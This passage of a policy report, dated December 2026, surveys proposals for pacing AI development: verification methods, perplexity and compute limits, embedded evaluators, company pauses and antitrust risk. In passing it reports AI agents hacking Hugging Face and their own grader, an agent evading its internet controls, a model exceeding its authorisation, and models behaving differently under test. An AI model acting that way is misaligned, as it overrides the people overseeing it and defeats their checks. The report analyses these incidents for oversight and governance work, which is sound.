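| **Tracking chips** | Chips missing from monitored sites | Needs reporting rules and access to suppliers | The size of each country's stock |
| **Records kept by chips** | Undeclared or misdescribed work | Some security features are common, but verification needs more research | Models, data and code, if protections fail |
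| **Devices between chips** | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Needs development and testing | Models, data and code, if protections fail |
| **Sensors and re-runs** | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Needs development and testing | Little from power readings, much more from re-runs |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Potentially any violation | Available now | Whatever the staff member reveals |
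| **Embedded evaluators** | Unsafe practices and broken commitments inside a company | In use since October 2026, with limits | Little, if the evaluators keep confidences |

### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but many of the answers are still theoretical. They warn that cheaters could probably get around the chip-based methods and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. How soon that progress comes depends on funding, pilot projects and attempts by friendly experts to break the systems. Chip makers may have a reason to help, because the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries if it could verify how foreign customers used its chips.

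"Verifying International Agreements on AI" describes six layers of verification, three technical and three based on people, and argues that each, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. Combining them should leave little room for cheating. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch 98% of violations. On the same assumption, the three based on people would catch 88%, but these are the most likely to fail together, because a government that can silence its staff weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

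Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and say their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. Much of the difference arises because their rules are blunter. They would put chips in monitored sites, station inspectors there with physical access, and ban large training runs. Better monitoring technology would let owners use their chips more freely with fewer inspections, but the halt could begin without it.

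An agreement to pace AI development may be easier to sign than one to halt it, but it may also be harder to check. Inspectors would have to judge whether a particular training run goes too far. That takes more information than confirming that nobody is running a large one, and it depends more heavily on technology that isn't ready.

### Choosing what to limit

An agreement that limits the wrong thing would fail even if inspectors could check it perfectly. The three main candidates for what to limit are the computing power used in training, the results of capability tests, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

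Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to check from outside, and inspectors can estimate it before a model is finished. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would be strict even by 2025 standards, since they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting it too high could be disastrous.

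Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Suppose training becomes twice as efficient every year. After three years, a run at the legal limit would produce a model that takes 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today, well above the amount used for either of those models. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit just to hold capabilities steady.

Capability tests come closer to measuring the dangers people fear. An agreement could require developers to test how much a model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and to deal with any serious risk before releasing the model widely. But testers can miss abilities they didn't think to look for, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Tests also can't prevent the creation of a dangerous model, because a model has to exist before it can be tested.

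#### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure. Researchers calculate it by testing a model on text it hasn't seen and recording the probability *p* that it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the next token a 50% chance would score 0.69.

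Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the rest of AI development mostly draws out abilities that a model gained by learning to predict text. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports the abilities that OpenAI has seen appear as the score fell. The middle column of this table converts the scores on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

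| Log-perplexity | Equivalent chance given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| **0.99** | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| **0.91** | 40% | GPT-4 could benefit from reasoning step by step |
| **0.76** | 47% | A model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems |
| **0.68 to 0.70** | About 50% | More major abilities, though OpenAI doesn't know which |

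Pachocki wants developers to agree on a score that none will exceed until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

A limit on perplexity has a major advantage over a limit on computing power because perplexity also reflects better training methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports that Tenobrus, a pseudonymous METR employee, considers it much better than computing power alone for this reason. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

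Pachocki also set out four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists:

- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable.
- The score doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made after the initial training, notably step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
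- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will mean larger jumps in ability.

The most damaging of these problems is that perplexity doesn't reflect later training. Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed almost all of the progress between them.

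Comparability looks easier to fix. OpenAI's figures were measured on its own internal code, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes, so other companies can't repeat the test. They would need a shared collection of text that none of them had trained on. Measuring the score per character would also help, because models divide text into tokens differently. The window in which OpenAI expects new abilities is only 0.02 wide, so a small difference in method could put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

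Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and said the conditions for passing the first limit should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Combining measures makes sense because each has weaknesses. But perplexity and capability tests both require access to the model and some assurance that the developer has no better one elsewhere. The measures that track capabilities most closely therefore require the most intrusive inspections.

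### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators, whom several developers promised to admit in September 2026, already provide some of that access. Outside testers used to see a model mainly when it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model can't assess.

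Embedding a team expands the access that outside reviewers already had. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received unpublished documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. An embedded team can also look for evidence that the company didn't think to offer.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening itself to outside evaluators. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built, but METR can say publicly what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees.

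METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can still publish freely, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November, and their assignments are narrower:

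- Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) and expects to test the company's monitors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing its tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

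The assessors can see some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But the terms Apollo accepted leave OpenAI with considerable control. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. It needs a formal statement from OpenAI or independent proof to publish something it learned in a conversation. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly how these limits affected its work.

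Critics say this isn't the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

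The criticism seems fair, judging by the published terms. An employee can follow an unexpected lead by asking a colleague, but an assessor who needs approval for each new contact will miss some of those leads. Companies have real secrets to protect, but Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that they can do so with fewer restrictions.

Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another problem. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to act as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

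Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI development. So far, their work at OpenAI concerns whether its models are safe, and none of the four announced assignments is to check that the company is keeping to an agreed pace. They could check this if developers agreed on a limit. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle assure each that the other was complying without revealing secrets. This would address OpenAI's complaint that it has to make safety decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing.

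China would have little reason to rely on an American non-profit in the same way. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore supports separate verification by the United States and China, so that neither has to trust the other's claims or an outsider's.

### What would remain hard to see

Better algorithms are the largest gap in verification. Inspectors can trace chips through sales records and electricity use, but a researcher can carry an idea for more efficient training in their head. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, which may look like ordinary use from outside.

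Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself, including some work on machine learning and anything that would undermine the inspections. This would make their agreement far more intrusive than a limit on hardware, because governments would have to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. The agreement would also depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers, and it is uncertain how well these would work against a determined government.

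## What AI companies have promised and done

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, with no inspections or penalties to enforce them. The early promises required little sacrifice. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic went further and held back training or releases at some disadvantage to themselves, so that year is the best test so far of whether other developers follow when one shows restraint.

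### Pledges before the race sped up

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

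A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because the study could only count what companies disclosed, and they have good reasons not to publish details of their security. But rivals see no more than the researchers did, so a company that keeps a promise privately does little to earn their trust.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks describing the risks they would not accept. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares these with risk management in other dangerous industries and scores them between 8% and 35%. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether the companies follow them. Each company also set its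 own limits, so it could keep its promise without slowing down.

Neither set of commitments asked companies to slow down because others were doing the same. The 2023 open letter did ask for that, but Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that no developer paused. He thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises to stop when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had no agreement with its rivals to pause, so it dropped the pledge without any of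 them breaking one.

### The summer of 2026

In July, employees of several frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement described in the first section. They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports. The statement showed each company that some of its rivals' staff shared its fears, but it didn't commit any employer to act.

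The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had disclosed similar, less severe incidents of its own.

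OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

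These interruptions were real but short, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors. He thought recursive self-improvement had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

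He proposed three steps, which companies and governments didn't have to take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

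Berkowitz reported that, within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. SpaceXAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expressed support too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

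Altman explained his position further a few days later. He wrote that "pacing" did not mean "stopping" and that progress would continue to be rapid, as The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports, but he accepted that it meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hoped other developers would build on this.

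The companies agreed on a general direction, but none named a date, a limit or an amount of delay, so there was no way to tell whether a company was keeping to what it had endorsed. The commitment to embedded evaluators was the only specific one that a rival matched that day.

OpenAI soon had to hold back again. On 20 September one of its agents got around the controls on its internet access during training, and the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. It later described the "real competitive cost", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The signatories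 of the July statement had doubted that a company could slow down alone. OpenAI did, but because its own model had failed a test, which is much easier than giving up a model that seems safe because the whole field is moving too fast.

### The November proposals

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had forced it to. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily, of which the delay was the largest sacrifice. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights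 and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, a shift that may matter as much as the pause.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. He also thinks US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which UA.News says will make up for some of the delay.

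#### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

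The comparison is apt because the wait matters more as AI research speeds up. The table shows the most that each wait could add to the time between one generation of models and the next, for two illustrative speeds:

| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **180 days** | 8% longer | 33% longer | 50% longer |
| **30 days** | 47% longer | 200% longer | 300% longer |

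However capable the models became, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year in which each helped build the next, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. The actual slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. It would also depend heavily on which models count as new. A company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that no single step advanced the frontier enough to trigger the wait.

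The waiting period is one of Amodei's five principles. The other four would require companies to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, submit to outside tests and audits, let evaluators work inside the company, and control how fast the frontier as a whole advances. A public agency or licensed testers could block the training or release of a dangerous model.

#### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

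A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit.

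They also wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they called on other developers to make the same commitment. A company could sincerely make this commitment and never slow down, as long as it remained confident of staying in control.

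Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives governments no specific role. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he thinks only a law can make every developer comply. In the game models, one fast competitor outside a voluntary standard can give all the others a reason to leave it, which supports his view.

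### Did restraint spread?

The main acts of restraint in 2026 had different effects on other companies:

| | What the company did | What prompted it | What other companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August** | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic paused some of its riskier training, while Meta and SpaceXAI released new models |
| **12 September** | Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators | Amodei's plan for pacing | OpenAI made the same promise that day |
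| **Late September** | OpenAI paused its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent's escape and failed tests | Google released four frontier models by 18 November |
| **November** | Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Its own decision | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

Transparency spread among companies within a day, but it's much harder to find a case in which one company stopped training because another had. Anthropic had its own security incidents to deal with when it paused in August, so that pause is not a clear example.

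Google is the most important test, because it endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay and has the resources to take the lead. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding ability. Self-improvement is the process Amodei most wants to slow, but on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited it for Gemini's progress, according to Constantin.

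The releases don't prove that Google ignored the September appeals. Companies finish most of a model's training well before they release it, so a decision to slow down in September might not affect releases until 2027. The same delay makes restraint hard to reward, because a company that slowed its training in September would have looked the same to its rivals in November as one that hadn't.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, two days after Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that anyone can download. These releases show that OpenAI's and Anthropic's troubles that summer didn't stop other companies from releasing models. Both came before the September essay, so they don't show whether Musk later acted on his support for it. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic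 also continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown.

In early November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* attributes the gain to help from AI itself. If a company works twice as fast and loses six weeks of the year, it still makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks before. Anthropic can therefore make a large sacrifice in its competition with rivals while the technology still advances faster than ever, leaving society with almost no relief from the pace at which it has to adapt.

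Some of the companies' staff think these measures fall short. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI think it is no longer safe to release their companies' strongest models, and some would halt the training of new ones.

### Who would stop if everyone else did

A developer in an assurance game would stop if it could trust the others to stop too. It gives up little by saying so publicly, and doing so could help rivals discover that they all want the same thing.

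Anthropic has come closest to committing in writing to pause if others do. In a mid-2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, Anthropic's conditions were that several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. The agreement would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Asked in an interview at Davos in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, Hassabis said he thought so.

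Amodei's November essay makes Anthropic's position harder to interpret. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If China paused too, only his first reason would no longer apply. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he wouldn't. The two statements can be consistent, because a temporary pause differs from an indefinite one. Still, a rival trying to work out whether Anthropic is playing an assurance game would want to know Amodei's answer.

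At the United Nations Security Council in September, Altman said that developers shouldn't train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, The Tribune reports. This is a different kind of commitment because it depends on the evidence about a particular system, not on what rivals do. OpenAI could end up stopping alone if it applied the condition strictly, but with a looser standard it might never stop, even if everyone else were ready to.

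### The commercial pressure

Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A training delay puts at risk the growth that investors expect from the company's next model, though it can go on selling its existing ones. Karpf notes that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion before it listed its shares. A company whose value depends on building better models will find it hard to slow down for long.

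Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, so it now answers to public shareholders as well. It is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a social purpose against profit. This gives them some protection if they choose caution, but disappointed investors can still sell their shares.

The market's first reaction was mild. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares, which had sold for $83 at the listing and briefly fallen below that price, were up about 8% at $98.85 on the morning Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter, or liked the prospect of a law that would slow its competitors. One morning's trading can't show which, and it is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay.

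Competition for staff can instead encourage companies to adopt safety practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He calls this a "race to the top". It could explain why companies so quickly copied the promise to admit evaluators. But it works best for practices that are visible and easy to copy. Amodei acknowledges that it works better for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

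### What competition law allows

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their main evidence is the executives' public exchanges on 12 September, but ETV Bharat reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the July statement. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

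Felstead had explained the legal danger in June. The Sherman Act, the main US law against deals between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", regardless of the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a classic example. A pause is an agreement among rivals to stop developing or releasing products, so a court might put it in that category.

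Safety might not be a sufficient defence even if a court did weigh the benefits. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead allows that a court could see AI differently, because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider that testing this defence could mean years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

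Much of the cooperation that would improve safety doesn't carry this risk. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, compares it with the sharing of information about cyberattacks, which US regulators said in 2014 was unlikely to break competition law. Roughly, the possibilities run from safest to riskiest like this:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
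| **A law requires every developer to pause** | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |
| **One company slows down by its own decision** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Companies share threats, flaws and incident reports** | Usually low, if they leave out business plans |
| **Each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses** | Uncertain, since one company's failed test could hold back another's product |
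| **Companies formally agree to pause** | High, and possibly illegal per se |

The option in the second row is lawful but, as Anthropic has argued, one company pausing alone mostly changes who is in front. Only the option in the last row could end a race. Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists. A vague understanding is therefore safer in court but much less useful.

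Competition officials are sceptical that AI companies need an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on security. Kanter's argument works if each company can make its own products safe without falling behind. Advocates of pacing deny that companies can do this, because they think the danger comes from how fast competition forces everyone to move.

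The companies disagree about how much the law holds them back. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to start reassuring the public. They may both be right, since OpenAI can let in evaluators and write safety cases on its own, but can't promise rivals that it will cap its models if they cap theirs without legal risk.

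*SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November to separate SpaceXAI from the case. The ruling was procedural, and the plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement. When Altman wrote "I agree with Dario", he may have been accepting a deal or only stating an opinion, and several executives stating the same opinion in public is weak evidence of a cartel. The suit could discourage coordination even if it fails, because it gives every company a reason to be careful about what it says to its competitors.

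### Whose interests a slowdown serves

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape its rules to keep others out. According to Ya Libnan, he argues that a large developer can spread the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments over a single family of models, but those costs would ruin the many small companies that build custom ones. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens this to makers of new medicines designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could get through.

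The strength of this charge depends on which models the rules would cover. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would affect a handful of companies, but not a small business that adapts an existing model. Rules for every model that someone could misuse would apply much more widely. Advocates of safety worry about smaller models too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards, so Sacks's fear that the rules would spread has some basis.

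Karpf makes almost the opposite complaint. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Anthropic's ambitions come first, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". In his view, all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, and the company would revise them if they got in its way. He doubts that evaluators can be independent if they hope to work for the company they assess, where even junior staff may earn around $400,000. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

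Chinese state media also saw self-interest in the plan. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they called it a response to competition from China and noted that Amodei wanted to widen the American lead. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds. A country can raise this objection without doubting that the technology is dangerous.

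Amodei's November essay is a better answer to Karpf than to Sacks. He wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution". He wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company seeking only to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz supports these positions but questions whether the required reports would have much force. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another that it treats as its real policy.

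A sincere company and a self-interested one would often do the same thing. Anthropic asks Congress to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, while it waits 14. A company that feared disaster might do that because it would lose its lead by waiting longer alone, without making its rivals any safer. A company that wanted to slow its competitors might do it too. The two kinds of company would act differently if a law passed that hurt Anthropic more than its rivals, or if the new model still wasn't safe enough to train by January.

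## What governments have agreed and refused

Unlike companies, governments can make restraint compulsory for every developer in their country, and then bargain with other countries over restraint there. The measures they have taken or proposed differ greatly in how much they require.

| What the measure asks for | Main examples by December 2026 | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| **Talking** | The AI summits, the US–China dialogue | No |
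| **Sharing information** | The US–China channel for AI incidents, incident reports under EU and California law | Only the laws do |
| **Testing and auditing** | The White House Accord, the EU's AI Act | Only the Act does |
| **Limiting development** | The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress | Only if it becomes law |

None of the measures in force limits how fast companies or countries may develop AI. The closest is the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which slows a rival but does not limit American developers.

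### The summits

Governments have held four large summits on AI, and the emphasis in their names has moved from safety to action and then impact. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a voluntary closing statement. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 dealt mostly with spreading the benefits of AI. The most lasting result is probably the government institutes that test models. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, at the time of the Bletchley summit.

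### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement. The promise was narrow. Neither side had much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war, and the promise did not cover AI systems that inform such decisions. War on the Rocks describes a false AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the two countries in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran.

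The Trump administration took up the subject in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing to start government talks on AI, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) recounts. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington in September, and each government published its own list of results. Both lists include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The details differ between China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the White House fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes:

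| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Name of the technology** | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | The list says "AI" throughout |

Asked about the new name, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it did not adopt the name. More importantly, China's separate account of the leaders' conversation includes the principle that AI must stay under human control, which is absent from the American passages on AI that The Korea Times quotes.

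The incident channel is the most practical result, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would call for its use or what each side would tell the other. A government that used it would often have to admit that one of its own companies or laboratories had lost control of something. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice after the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk and lied about it.

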